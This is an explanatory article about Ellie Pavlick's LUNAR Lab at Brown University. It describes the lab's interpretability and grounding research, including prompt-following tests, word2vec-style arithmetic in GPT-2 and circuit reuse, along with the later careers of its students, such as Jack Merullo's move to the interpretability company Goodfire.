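# Students and alumni of Ellie Pavlick's LUNAR Lab and their later careers

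## What is the LUNAR Lab, and who trains there?

The Language Understanding and Representation (LUNAR) Lab is a research group at Brown University. It is led by Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the part of artificial intelligence that deals with human language. The group studies how people use language and what happens inside language models. These models are neural networks trained to predict text, and they can then answer questions or carry out tasks. The lab's former students have gone to AI companies, other universities and, in at least one case, a hedge fund.

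### Pavlick and the lab

Pavlick finished two bachelor's degrees in 2012, one in economics at Johns Hopkins University and one in saxophone performance at the Peabody Conservatory. She earned a doctorate in computer and information science at the University of Pennsylvania in 2017, according to Brown's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign.

Sources disagree on whether Pavlick arrived at Brown in 2017 or 2018. Brown CS News' *Vasileios Kemerlis And Ellie Pavlick Receive Promotions* (2024) gives 2017, straight after her doctorate, while the Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Community Spotlight* (2024) gives 2018. The Brown Daily Herald's *New CS professor Pavlick seeks to unite tech, language*, published during her first semester, supports the later date. It reports that she joined in July after a year at Google Research in New York, which only fits 2018 if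 she finished her doctorate in 2017.

Pavlick started the lab at once. Within weeks it had unusually many students for a new group, among them Aaron Traylor, Albert Webson and Roma Patel. She had also begun approaching Brown faculty in other areas, including Stefanie Tellex, George Konidaris and Michael Littman, partly to explore how language fits in with robotics.

Brown made Pavlick the Manning Assistant Professor of Computer Science in 2020 and promoted her to associate professor with tenure from 1 July 2024. She became the Briger Family Distinguished Associate Professor the same day, according to Brown CS News' *Ellie Pavlick Receives A Distinguished Named Chair* (2024). Undated listings from Brown CS and the Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign also describe her as associate chair of the department and an associate professor of linguistics and of cognitive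 and psychological sciences.

In July 2025 Brown University (2025) announced a $20 million grant from the US National Science Foundation for the AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants (ARIA), which Pavlick leads. Its researchers aim to develop trustworthy AI assistants, motivated by their use in mental and behavioural health. Brown Alumni Magazine's *AI human understanding and values* (2025) confirmed in December 2025 that Pavlick also works as a research scientist at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind.

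Pavlick writes on her Brown page that the lab studies how people form concepts, reason, learn and generalise, how computational models do the same, and what comparing the two can teach. In early 2025, she and Michael Frank, who directs Brown's Center for Computational Brain Science, published one such comparison. They found that people and AI systems both combine fast learning, which picks up a new rule from a few examples, with slow learning, which builds skill through repetition. Brown Alumni Magazine also reported a trade-off common to both, in which the harder a task is to complete correctly, the more likely the learner is to remember it long term.

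Two former doctoral students have described working in the lab. Webson recalled arguing with Pavlick over every paragraph and figure in their papers. He also recalled running every experiment with eight random seeds, or starting points, to reduce the chance that a result was due to luck, and said the statistical tests were open to anyone who wanted to reproduce them. Patel remembered Pavlick encouraging even untrained first-year students to take full ownership of their research. Both were speaking for department announcements that celebrated Pavlick's advancement, so they were unlikely to criticize her, though Webson's detail about the seeds is specific.

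### How the lab studies a language model

Suppose a language model has to respond to this text, called a prompt: "The card shows a blue circle and a red square. The colour of the circle is". The model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, each of which changes them. A pattern of numbers that stands for a word, an object or an idea is called a representation. Some layers may contain representations of blue, of circle, and of this particular blue circle.

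The model has to produce the answer at the end of the prompt, but the word "blue" appears near the start. Attention heads are components that move information from one position in the text to another, so they can carry the colour to the end. A small set of components that together do one job is called a circuit. Here, one head might identify which shape the question is about, and another might retrieve its colour.

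Compositionality means building the meaning of a whole from the meanings of its parts. A model that composes "blue" with "circle" should also be able to compose "blue triangle", even if that pair is rare in its training text, and it should not apply "blue" to a square when only the circle is blue.

Grounding is the connection between a word and what it refers to. It seems to be a problem for a model that has only read text, since the model has never seen blue. In Quanta Magazine's interview *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?*, Pavlick suggested that the relations among colours might give a model much of what people get from seeing them. One test used the numerical codes by which computers specify colours. The experimenters "rotated" the codes, pairing "yellow" with the code for green and so on through the palette, so that a model could not succeed by reciting codes from its training text. When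 asked for green, the model gave the rotated code. Pavlick took this as a sign of some consistency in how the model represents colours.

The colour experiment tests behaviour by comparing a model's inputs with its outputs. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) ran a more elaborate behavioural test in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, using a task that psychologists had already given to people. The learner gets small sets of objects that vary in size, colour and shape, and has to work out what makes an object "wudsy", an invented word. If the rule is "blue", every blue circle is wudsy. If the rule is "blue or small, but not both", a medium blue circle is wudsy but a small blue circle is not. Some rules depend on the rest of the set, such as being the only medium-sized object in it. People saw pictures, while the models read written descriptions and labelled each object.

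Across four experiments, the language models fitted human behaviour at least as well as the best earlier computer models of the task. Those earlier models start with a library of logical operations such as "and", "or" and "not", and use probability to search for a rule that explains the examples. Language models have no such library, and they made different predictions about which rules a learner would infer. Loo and colleagues conclude that the networks are probably not just running the older method. It is harder to tell from behaviour what they do instead, because two systems could label every blue circle alike by following different steps.

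Interpretability, research into what a network represents and computes internally, tries to close that gap. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of it that looks for the steps and components behind an output, and its characteristic experiment is the causal intervention. For example, a researcher might use two prompts that both mention a red square and differ only in whether the circle is blue or green. She runs the model on the blue-circle prompt and saves the numbers at the place in the network that seems to hold the circle's colour. Then she runs it on the green-circle prompt, overwrites the numbers at that place with the saved ones, and lets the network finish. If the model now says the circle is blue but still says the square is red, that place carries the circle's colour to the answer. If nothing changes, the colour may be readable there without affecting what the model does. Pavlick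 says in the Quanta Magazine interview that an internal structure has to play a causal role before she would start to call it meaning.

One weakness of interventions is that they can push a network into a state it would never reach on its own. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and found that its representations of the seven days lie in order around a loop. They then moved the model's internal state from one day to another in fifty steps, along two different routes.

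The model's answers passed smoothly through the days in between when the intervention followed the curve of the loop. When it followed a straight line across the middle, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and in some of the tasks unrelated words became more likely than any sensible answer near the halfway point. The result of an intervention therefore depends on the numbers the experimenter puts in. Copying numbers that the network produced on another prompt, as with the two circles, avoids part of the problem, but the mixture of old and new numbers may still never occur in ordinary use.

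### Who counts as a student of the lab

The clearest examples of lab trainees are the doctoral students Pavlick advises or co-advises. Since 2018 they have included Roma Patel, Albert Webson, Charles Lovering, Aaron Traylor, Dylan Ebert, Jack Merullo, Michael Lepori, Tian Yun and Apoorv Khandelwal.

Many doctoral students have a second adviser from another field, which suits a lab whose research is only partly about computing. *Symbols and Grounding in LLMs* (2024), UQAM's notice for a talk Pavlick gave at the Montreal university, lists Brown's robotics and visual computing labs and its cognitive science department as collaborators. Tellex, Konidaris and Littman, all contacts from 2018, later sat on Patel's thesis committee.

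Aalok Sathe is a current example, described in an undated Brown University profile as a second-year graduate student in both Frank's lab and Pavlick's. The profile lists Sathe's interests as language, memory and how intelligent systems build internal models of the world. Before Brown, Sathe managed an MIT lab that studies how the brain processes language. Master's students can also have two advisers. Lu, in the second year of a master's degree in September 2025, worked under Pavlick and Carsten Eickhoff, a specialist in AI for medicine.

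Other groups can therefore claim the same people. The psychologist Roman Feiman's lab lists Traylor as a former graduate student and Alyssa Loo as a former thesis student. Co-authorship is an even looser tie, since a person can publish with Pavlick but have trained with someone else. Usha Bhalla, for example, is better described as a collaborator of the lab than an alumna. According to Harvard's Kempner Institute, Bhalla wrote an undergraduate thesis at Brown with Chen Sun, who works on computer vision. Bhalla's link to the lab is a paper with Yun, Pavlick and Sun on whether models that combine images and text learn primitive concepts.

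### Undergraduates and master's students

Several people did research with Pavlick before starting a doctorate, or without ever starting one. Pavlick advised Qinan Yu, who took a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science and a master's in computer science at Brown at the same time. In 2023 Yu, Merullo and Pavlick published a study of what a model does when its prompt contradicts a fact it has learned, such as by saying that the capital of Poland is London. They found individual attention heads that favoured the learned answer and others that favoured the answer in the prompt. Turning one head's contribution up or down could make the model follow the prompt up to 88% of the time.

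Yu began a doctorate at Stanford in September 2024 and has kept working on closely related topics, including in a May 2025 paper on steering language models through their representations.

Tianze Hua earned a degree in computer science and philosophy at Tufts University, took a master's at Brown from 2023 to 2025, and stayed there to begin a doctorate under Pavlick. In an early project, Hua, Yun and Pavlick used an artificial task based on the board game Othello, with the moves written in several made-up languages. They found that a model could learn a representation common to all the languages and still fail to transfer what it had learned in one language to another.

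Hua explains the case for interpretability through the question of whether a model "understands English". Answering it requires a workable definition of understanding and enough knowledge of the model's inner workings. Hua thinks philosophers may never settle the definition, but that researchers can get concrete answers about the inner workings.

Bhalla, the collaborator from Sun's group, also went into interpretability, as a doctoral student at Harvard. Bhalla lists Hima Lakkaraju and Hanspeter Pfister as advisers and says applications in medicine and fairness motivate the work. Bhalla worked again with someone from Pavlick's lab, Merullo, as a co-author of Wurgaft and colleagues' paper on the weekday experiments. The paper gives Bhalla's affiliation as Harvard in May 2026.

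The remaining three left for industry. Loo, the lead author of the "wudsy" study, was an undergraduate thesis student in Feiman's lab in 2023 and 2024. That lab's *Lab Alumni* list, published by Brown University, lists Loo as working in AI and machine learning research at Google. The list is undated but has entries up to 2024.

Kunal Handa studied linguistics and computer science at Brown and worked with Pavlick and Sun. In 2023 Handa joined OATML, a machine learning group at Oxford, for a research master's. OATML describes the Brown project as a study of how grounded representations emerge in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward. Yun and Zilai Zeng led the experiment, in which a model had to navigate a simple grid world after seeing only the starting layout. The researchers could reconstruct reasonably well how the grid looked at later moments from the model's internal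 activity.

Handa is a research scientist at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, according to a personal site whose newest entries date from 2025. Handa's research there examines how society uses AI, including which economic tasks people use it for and how university students use it. After leaving Brown, Handa wrote a 2024 paper with Pavlick and others on how language models can find out what a person prefers.

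Suraj Anand was a research assistant in the LUNAR Lab from 2022 to 2024, while finishing a bachelor's and a master's degree. Anand's thesis, *How to Promote Structural In-Context Learning with Forgetting*, is about two ways a model can reach an answer, using either what it stored during training or what the prompt supplies. The "wudsy" task depends on the prompt, since no training text explains the word. Anand developed a technique called temporary forgetting to control which of the two a model relies on, and tested it on small models and on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Anand published a paper on the technique with Lepori, Merullo and Pavlick in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. ML Anthology lists the paper as *Dual Process Learning*.

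In another project, Anand tracked grammatical information through 28 stages of a model's training and found that it moved towards earlier layers as training went on. Since August 2024 Anand has worked in New York as a quantitative researcher at Point72/Cubist, part of a hedge fund. Anand's July 2025 résumé (Anand, 2025) lists the job and describes trading signals drawn from text, and a system that uses language models to extract structured knowledge from internal notes and emails.

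## What did the earlier doctoral students study, and where did they go?

Brown University's computer science department lists Pavlick's first five doctoral graduates in its *PhD Theses*, with Roma Patel, Albert Webson, Charles Lovering and Dylan Ebert under 2023 and Aaron Traylor under 2024. When they started, researchers mostly took a language model and trained it further for one task. By the time they left, millions of people were typing instructions to chatbots in plain English. Much of the group's work asks whether a model that gives the right answer has understood the words or reached the answer some other way. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the scores below don't describe current models.

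### Roma Patel: directions and colours in a world made of text

Patel's thesis is *Grounding Language Models in World Models*. Patel wrote several early papers with Tellex and Pavlick about robots, including a robot that fetches an object from a description. Unlike the language models of 2021, which had only text, a robot can observe the object with a camera.

Such a model could learn from text that north and south are opposites, but not which way to walk when someone says "go north". In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) asked how much of this a model could learn from a few examples. In their analogy, a person lost in the woods who is shown which way is north knows at once where south is. They would reason the same way if someone pointed east and called it north, because they rely on how the directions relate to each other.

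The experiments used small worlds written in a form that a text-only model could process. For directions and spatial words, each world was a grid of zeros, with between one and eight rows and columns, containing a single 1. The position of the 1 stood for one of eight compass directions or six spatial words such as "left" and "top", so a 1 in the top right corner meant "northeast". For colours, the world was a list of 367 names with the numerical codes that computers use for them. The model was given solved examples in its prompt, with no further training, and then had to name a new case.

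They tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and GPT-3, with 175 billion. In the easier test, the prompt held 20 examples covering all the words, and only the grid was new. GPT-3 gave the right spatial word 45% of the time, compared with 16% for guessing among the six words. The smallest GPT-2 scored 11%, worse than guessing, partly because it often produced words unrelated to the task.

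In the harder test, the examples left out some of the words. A model might see examples of north, east and northeast, then be given grids whose answers were south, west and southwest. GPT-3 got 30% of the compass directions right, or 60% if any of its three answers counted. Anyone who knows the compass directions would do far better, so the score alone is not impressive.

To check whether GPT-3 was just reciting, Patel and Pavlick used the kind of rotation Pavlick described to Quanta Magazine, which gives every word a new position but keeps its relation to the others. GPT-3 still scored 29% on the held-out compass directions. When they assigned the words to positions at random, which destroys those relations, its score fell to 8%. GPT-3 must therefore have used some information about how the directions relate to each other.

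The colour result is weaker. The model was given a colour's code and had to name the colour. The prompt contained six basic colours and 57 others from one region of the colour space, and the test colours came from elsewhere. GPT-3's accuracy is over 40% in the paper's text but 23% in its results table. The lower figure is more believable, since accuracy in the same table is only 34% when any of three answers could count.

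The scoring was also generous. A model earned full credit for any part of the right name, such as "red" for "deep tuscan red", so it could get "navy blue" right by answering "blue", a word already in its prompt. Patel and Pavlick report that stricter scoring lowered the numbers without changing the pattern. GPT-3's wrong answers, such as "wine" for dark red, tended to be much closer to the target than a randomly chosen colour would be.

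As a student, Patel gave a talk on a broader version of the project. According to NLP with Friends' *Roma Patel*, that version also covered quantities and changes of state, and it involved training the models further on the text worlds. The published experiment is narrower and leaves the models unchanged, which makes it easier to attribute the result to what they had already learned from text.

Later researchers also used grids to test language models. *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* (2023) cites the study as evidence that GPT-3 could ground direction words, and uses controlled grid tests of its own. Sidhu and Hockenmaier's *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026) found that by March 2026 the newest models could solve a much harder set of text-only tasks, including navigating, locating objects and recognising structures from coordinates. Most other models handled basic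 grids but struggled with three-dimensional shapes and with directions relative to an agent's own position. Models also trained on images had no general advantage. That fits Patel and Pavlick's suggestion that text can supply much of the structure, though it may also mean that those models make poor use of visual information.

During the doctorate, Patel spent summers at Google (2019), DeepMind (2020) and Microsoft (2021). The DeepMind internship was on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several systems learn while interacting, and it led Patel towards game theory. In *Game-theoretic Vocabulary Selection for Text Classification Tasks* (2021), Patel, Garnelo and colleagues treated words as members of a team. Game theory has formulas for how much each member contributes to a joint result, and the researchers approximated these to decide which words a text classifier needs most. Their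 selections performed better than those based on word frequency and on standard statistical weights.

Patel has since worked with two of the same co-authors, Ian Gemp and Yoram Bachrach, on steering language models with methods for solving games. Patel's publication list also includes a paper on how different groups of people disagree when they judge the safety of material that combines media such as text and images. Patel's interest in safety predates the job, as a Brown University page from Patel's fourth year as a doctoral student lists safer and more ethical systems as a reason to study interpretability.

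According to Patel's personal site, Patel is a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, where Pavlick also works. The site's newest dated entry, from September 2024, announces a summer-school talk on the safety and ethics of language models.

### Albert Webson: whether models follow their instructions

Webson took a master's in philosophy alongside his doctorate in computer science, and wrote a thesis called *Tuning Language Models to Follow Instructions*. His best-known experiments use natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, if a text says that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe, it does not follow that a female rabbit is a buck, even though the two sentences share most of their words.

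By 2021 researchers had found that models learned such tasks from fewer examples when each example came with a written question. A natural explanation was that models used the question as an instruction, as a person would. Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested that explanation in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* by deliberately writing bad questions.

They wrote more than 30 templates for presenting a pair of sentences. Some included the proper question, whether the second sentence followed from the first. Others included a related but different question, such as whether one sentence paraphrased the other, or an unrelated one, such as whether the text was sports news. Another group had an irrelevant remark between the sentences, such as how long to boil bonito flakes for stock, and the last group added no words.

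The models ranged in size from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3. Most were trained on between 4 and 256 solved examples, while GPT-3's examples were included in the prompt. The experiments used four random seeds, though Webson recalled that the lab usually used eight.

Every model learned as quickly with the remark about bonito flakes as with a proper question. The misleading questions had less consistent effects. Some models did worse with the related ones, others with the unrelated ones, and GPT-3 did about equally well with both. Webson and Pavlick also tested T0++, a model trained to follow written instructions, without giving it any examples. It scored 78% when the prompt asked whether the second sentence was grammatical, the same as with one of the proper questions. Since all the sentences were grammatical, a model that answered the grammar question correctly would have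 scored only 52.7%.

The models were sensitive to their prompts, though often to the wrong parts of them. Templates with no added words did much worse than the others, so the models weren't ignoring those words altogether. The required answer words also mattered a great deal. Swapping "yes" and "no" lowered ALBERT's score by about 22 percentage points after 32 examples. One version of T0 learned faster from an irrelevant or misleading question answered with "yes" or "no" than from a proper question answered with "cat" or "dog". A person would find the "cat" and "dog" answers odd but could pick them up in a few tries.

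Webson had helped build one of the models he was criticising. Underline's *Albert Webson*, a speaker biography on a site that hosts conference talks, describes him as co-first author of T0 and "a critic of my own work". T0's makers rewrote more than 60 datasets with hundreds of hand-written prompts and trained a model on the results so that it could attempt new tasks without examples. They kept inference tasks out of the training, which made inference a fair test. The training had some effect. T0++, the version trained on the most datasets, was the only model in the study to score significantly higher on average with proper questions than with every kind of bad question, and it did so only when given no examples.

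The argument also depended on an assumption about people. Webson and Pavlick wrote that it was hard to imagine a person scoring 72%, as T0++ had, when the only prompt was a remark about Middle English grammar. Two years later, they and two undergraduates, Alyssa Loo and Qinan Yu, tested this assumption. For *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023), they collected 597 responses from people in the United States, then dropped 93 participants who had finished too quickly. They counted only each person's first item, so nobody could learn the task by practising. For the misleading questions, they chose sentences for which the answer to the question was the opposite of the inference answer. In the rabbit example, the answer to "Do these share many similar words?" is yes, while the inference answer is no.

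With the Middle English remark, people scored 79%. T0++ and Flan-T5, another model trained on instructions, both scored 83%, GPT-4 75% and GPT-3.5 67%. People who receive two sentences and no useful question apparently tend to check whether one follows from the other. The new sentences were deliberately easy, so the 79% is not directly comparable with the earlier 72%. Even so, given this result, a model's success with an irrelevant prompt is no longer a reason to think it is unlike a person.

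People and most of the models responded differently to misleading questions. When the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question and so scored zero on inference. T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100% on inference and the other two models scored 60%, so the models were often judging inference instead of answering the question in the prompt. Across all the misleading prompts, GPT-4 came closer to the human pattern, though results varied widely between prompts.

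A small pilot complicates the comparison further. Undergraduates answered 32 items under a single instruction, and some were told after each answer whether it was right as an inference. One student, whose instruction was about paraphrasing, soon worked out the real task from this feedback. Another, whose instruction was about grammar, got confused and relied on gut reactions. Only eight students received feedback, but most of the 2021 results came from models that had seen solved examples, and people who learn the right answers can also learn to disregard an instruction. The original criticism still holds in a narrower form, because without examples several models of the time did inference even when the prompt clearly asked for something else.

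Webson kept working on training models to follow instructions. He co-authored the 2022 paper behind Flan-T5 and a 2023 paper with Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, the 2023 paper, extended T0's method beyond English by applying it to two multilingual models. No first-hand page was found that gives his position after Brown, and the Underline biography still describes him as a student there.

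### Charles Lovering: from internals to evaluation

Before coming to Brown in 2018, Lovering did a master's project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute on finding the evidence for claims in academic papers. Lovering's doctoral thesis, *Understanding the Structure of Neural Networks*, is about what goes on inside models.

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, which Lovering published in 2021 with Rohan Jha, Tal Linzen and Pavlick, concerns a problem that also affects Webson's experiments. An inductive bias is a learner's preference among rules that fit its training data equally well. For example, in a set of inference examples, the second sentence might follow from the first whenever the two share most of their words. A model trained on this set could learn what "follows from" means or learn to look for shared words. Both rules would give perfect scores until the model was tested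 on two sentences that share most of their words but where the second doesn't follow from the first.

Webson and Pavlick cite the paper when they consider an objection to their own results, that their models may have been able to follow the instructions but relied on a shortcut in the examples because it was easier. They answer that, for a given random seed, every model received the same examples with the same shortcuts, so shortcuts alone cannot explain why some prompts worked better than others. They acknowledge that a prompt's wording might affect which shortcut a model learns.

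Lovering also studied networks that play games. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* looks inside one of them for concepts that its win rate alone could not reveal.

According to an undated personal site, Lovering has been a research scientist at Kensho Technologies, an AI company owned by S&P Global, since finishing the doctorate. Lovering describes the doctoral work as mostly about models' internals and the work at Kensho as mostly about their behaviour. Behavioural tests also work on commercial models whose makers keep the internals private.

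The newer papers on the site fit that description, including *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* and *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*. A third, *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, is close in topic to the master's project on claims and evidence.

### Aaron Traylor and Dylan Ebert: logic and verbs

Traylor studied logic, with Pavlick and Feiman as advisers. On a student website, Traylor asks how a model that doesn't explicitly represent logical rules would have to behave before anyone could credit it with logical reasoning, and whether people learn logic or are born with it.

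In *AND does not mean OR* (2021), Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick studied how language models represent logical connectives. They used formal languages because the rules are exact and known in advance, while ordinary text is a poor test because "or" sometimes allows both options and sometimes rules one out. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Implicit Logic from Physical Reasoning?* (2023), the same three asked whether a network could learn logic from the behaviour of objects. This question is closer to Feiman's field, since young children also have to deal with objects before they can follow an argument in words.

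Traylor's 2024 thesis was titled *The Emergence of Symbolic Structure from Data in Prototype Neural Networks*. Traylor interned with Microsoft's Turing team in the summers of 2022 and 2023. The alumni list of Feiman's lab at Brown University, which has entries up to 2024, gives Microsoft Research as Traylor's later employer.

Ebert studied grounding by collecting language together with the scene it described, whereas Patel tested how far a model could get with text alone. Underline's *Dylan Ebert* describes the New Brown Corpus, a virtual reality dataset inspired by the way children acquire language. Virtual reality suits this purpose because the computer already has the position of every object at each moment, while a researcher with a video of a real kitchen has to work out the positions from the images.

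This kind of record should be especially useful for verbs. A single picture can show what a ball is, but rolling and bouncing differ in how the ball moves. Ebert's thesis, *Modeling Verb Meaning with Trajectories*, explores this idea through trajectories, the paths objects follow through space. I found no source for Ebert's job after Brown.

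## How did Jack Merullo's doctoral work lead to an interpretability company?

Jack Merullo studies the steps language models take to reach their answers. He did this work at Brown and now does it at Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability. Pavlick and Carsten Eickhoff supervised his doctorate, which he began after a computer science degree at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. His affiliation is Brown on a paper from June 2024 and Goodfire on one from October 2025, so he moved between those dates. No source found gives the title or date of his thesis.

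Merullo also co-wrote a study of pre-training on academic budgets, but four papers on what happens inside models lead most directly to the work at Goodfire.

### Connecting a vision model to a language model

Patel had tested whether a language model could ground words in small worlds written as text, whereas Merullo used real pictures. For *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), Merullo, Castricato and colleagues took two networks that other researchers had trained separately: an image encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers, and GPT-J, a text-only language model with 6 billion parameters. They froze both so that further training could not change them.

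They placed a single linear map between the image encoder and GPT-J, which multiplies the encoder's numbers by a set of weights and adds up the results. A linear map can rotate or stretch a representation, but it applies the same transformation to every picture. They trained only the map, using captioned images, and fed its output to GPT-J in the positions where words would normally go.

With this simple map, GPT-J described pictures and answered questions about them at a level competitive with MAGMA, whose training also adjusts the networks on either side of its map. The simple map should have failed if GPT-J and the image network organised their concepts in unrelated ways.

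The researchers compared three main encoders. CLIP had learned from images with full captions, NF-ResNet from images sorted into named categories, and BEIT from images alone. All three were equally good at conveying visual properties, such as whether an animal was large or small, but BEIT was worse at conveying which animal it was, such as a hippo or an elephant. Training on images alone therefore seems to produce much of the structure that language models learn from text, though exposure to language helps separate the named categories.

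The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because each picture took up 144 positions in the prompt with CLIP, 196 with BEIT and only two with NF-ResNet. GPT-J could also name objects without detecting them in the picture. For example, once it had identified a beach, it might mention a sandcastle simply because the two often appear together in text.

### From Poland to Warsaw

Word2vec, a 2013 program, gives each word one fixed list of numbers, called a vector. Its developers reported that the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick looked for similar arithmetic in much more complicated models.

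They gave GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, Somalia's capital as an example and then asked it for Poland's. After each layer, they converted the model's internal state into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. The early layers gave nonsense. Layers 15 to 18 gave "Poland", and layer 19 gave "Warsaw".

The switch came from the layer's feed-forward network, a component that, unlike an attention head, processes each position in the text separately. It works by adding a vector to the model's state:

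state for "Poland" + update ≈ state for "Warsaw"

To find out whether the update meant "Warsaw" or "capital of", the researchers saved it and used it elsewhere. They wrote a prompt that repeated the words "table mug free China", stopping just before "China" was due again. Nothing in the prompt concerned capitals. They then replaced the output of the feed-forward networks in layers 18 to 23 with the saved update, and the model's top prediction became "Beijing":

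state for "China" + the same update ≈ state for "Beijing"

The update worked less well across the whole set of countries. The right capital rose from about 10th to 3rd place on average, but came first only 21.3% of the time. Similar updates succeeded 53.5% of the time at capitalising a word and 7.8% of the time at putting a verb in the past tense. In about 37% of the capital-city cases the update had no real effect, perhaps because the model had never learned those capitals well.

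The mechanism also appeared only for one-to-one relations, and two of the three updates had weaker effects in GPT-J. A later paper, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025), may explain some of the failures. A model's representation of "boat" holds facts about spelling and rhyme as well as meaning, and the paper argues that the arithmetic works only within the part that carries meaning.

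The model did not seem to use this mechanism when the answer was already in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues removed 24 feed-forward networks from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, and gave it a task about the colours of objects. Accuracy dropped 17% when the model could copy the colour word, but fell to 1% when it also had to capitalise the word. Feed-forward networks seem to matter most for what a model learned in training, and attention heads for what it can copy from the prompt. In Yu's experiment with London as the capital of Poland, those two sources conflicted.

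### One circuit for two tasks

If a model used a different circuit for every task, a full list of its circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tested whether two seemingly different tasks share a circuit.

In the first task, Matthew and Robert have fun at school, Robert gives a ring to someone, and the model has to supply "Matthew". Other researchers had already worked out the circuit in GPT-2 Small. Some heads detect that "Robert" appears twice, inhibition heads then send a signal to avoid that name, and mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

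The second task lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. The researchers used path patching to find the heads involved. They replaced one head's output with its output on a nearly identical prompt, and held most of the model fixed so that the change could reach only the components they were studying.

The two circuits in GPT-2 Medium contained 32 heads, and both tasks used 25 of them (78%). The names task also used three inhibition heads and a "negative" mover head, which makes the model less likely to produce whatever the head attends to. The colour task instead used three heads that gather information about which object the question is about.

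GPT-2 Medium got 49.6% of the colour questions right, although it always chose one of the three colours offered. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal across all the colours. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% without any new mistakes.

This repair isn't usable in practice because the experimenters had to know which colours were wrong. But it made the mover heads attend less to those colours, as expected from the names circuit, and roughly tripled these heads' contribution to the output. The inhibition heads can therefore do the same job in both tasks if they receive the right signal. Merullo and colleagues suspect that information about which object the question concerns arrives too late for the inhibition heads to use.

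Both tasks involve choosing among words in the prompt, so they may be unusually likely to share circuitry. The paper mentions a circuit for comparing years that has essentially no overlap with the names circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) treats the study as evidence that reuse can occur, but warns against assuming either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

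### How heads pass information between layers

The inhibition heads are in earlier layers than the mover heads, so the signal has to travel between them. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for it in the weights of GPT-2 Small. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix (a table of weights) into simple components:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

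Each component reads one pattern of numbers from the model's state and writes another, and s gives its strength. The researchers then calculated how closely the pattern one head writes matches the pattern a later head reads. Comparing whole heads gave mostly noise, but the signal was clear when they compared individual components. In one inhibition head, a single component matched the mover head far better than the other 63 did.

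Removing the best-matching component from one inhibition head generally reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7% to 14%. Turning a component up or down switched whether the model avoided the first or the second name, regardless of what the names were. The channel therefore carries a name's position in a list and no information about the name itself.

This helped explain why the model struggled with a task in which it saw a list of objects, then the same list shuffled with one missing, and had to name the missing object. It did worse as the list grew and tended to choose the last item. By varying three inhibition components together, the researchers could direct the mover head to particular items. Each item had its own region in this three-dimensional space, but the regions shrank and broke up when the list reached around nine or ten items.

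Setting the components to the region for the correct item raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the same as the unaltered model's accuracy with four. As with the colours, the experimenters had to know the answer to make this change.

Other researchers had warned that interventions like these can create an illusion of control, so Merullo and colleagues swapped the signals between pairs of nearly identical prompts. The swap reduced the difference between the two names' scores by 97.5% but changed the model's choice only 35% of the time, so the channel is important but probably doesn't act alone. Their method also relied on earlier research identifying the heads, and part of the method does not work cleanly on models with rotary position embeddings, which many newer models use to track word order.

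### Goodfire and circuit tracing

Goodfire studies scientific models as well as language models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) cites Goodfire's discovery of biologically relevant structure inside Evo 2, a biology model from the Arc Institute. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will independently evaluate OpenAI's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

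OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz also thinks it falls short of the promise, though he considers the four partners credible.

Merullo is the contact author of Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. The undated article stays close to his doctoral work, returning to GPT-2 Small and the year-comparing circuit from the reuse paper. The prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and any number above 11 is a sensible answer. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues had used careful interventions to find neurons that make earlier years less likely and later years more likely.

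The Goodfire team wanted to know whether cross-layer transcoders, a newer, more automatic method introduced by researchers at Anthropic, would find the same mechanism. These transcoders imitate a model's feed-forward networks using many "features". Only a few features are active at a time, which makes each one easier to interpret. Goodfire's version had 589,824 features.

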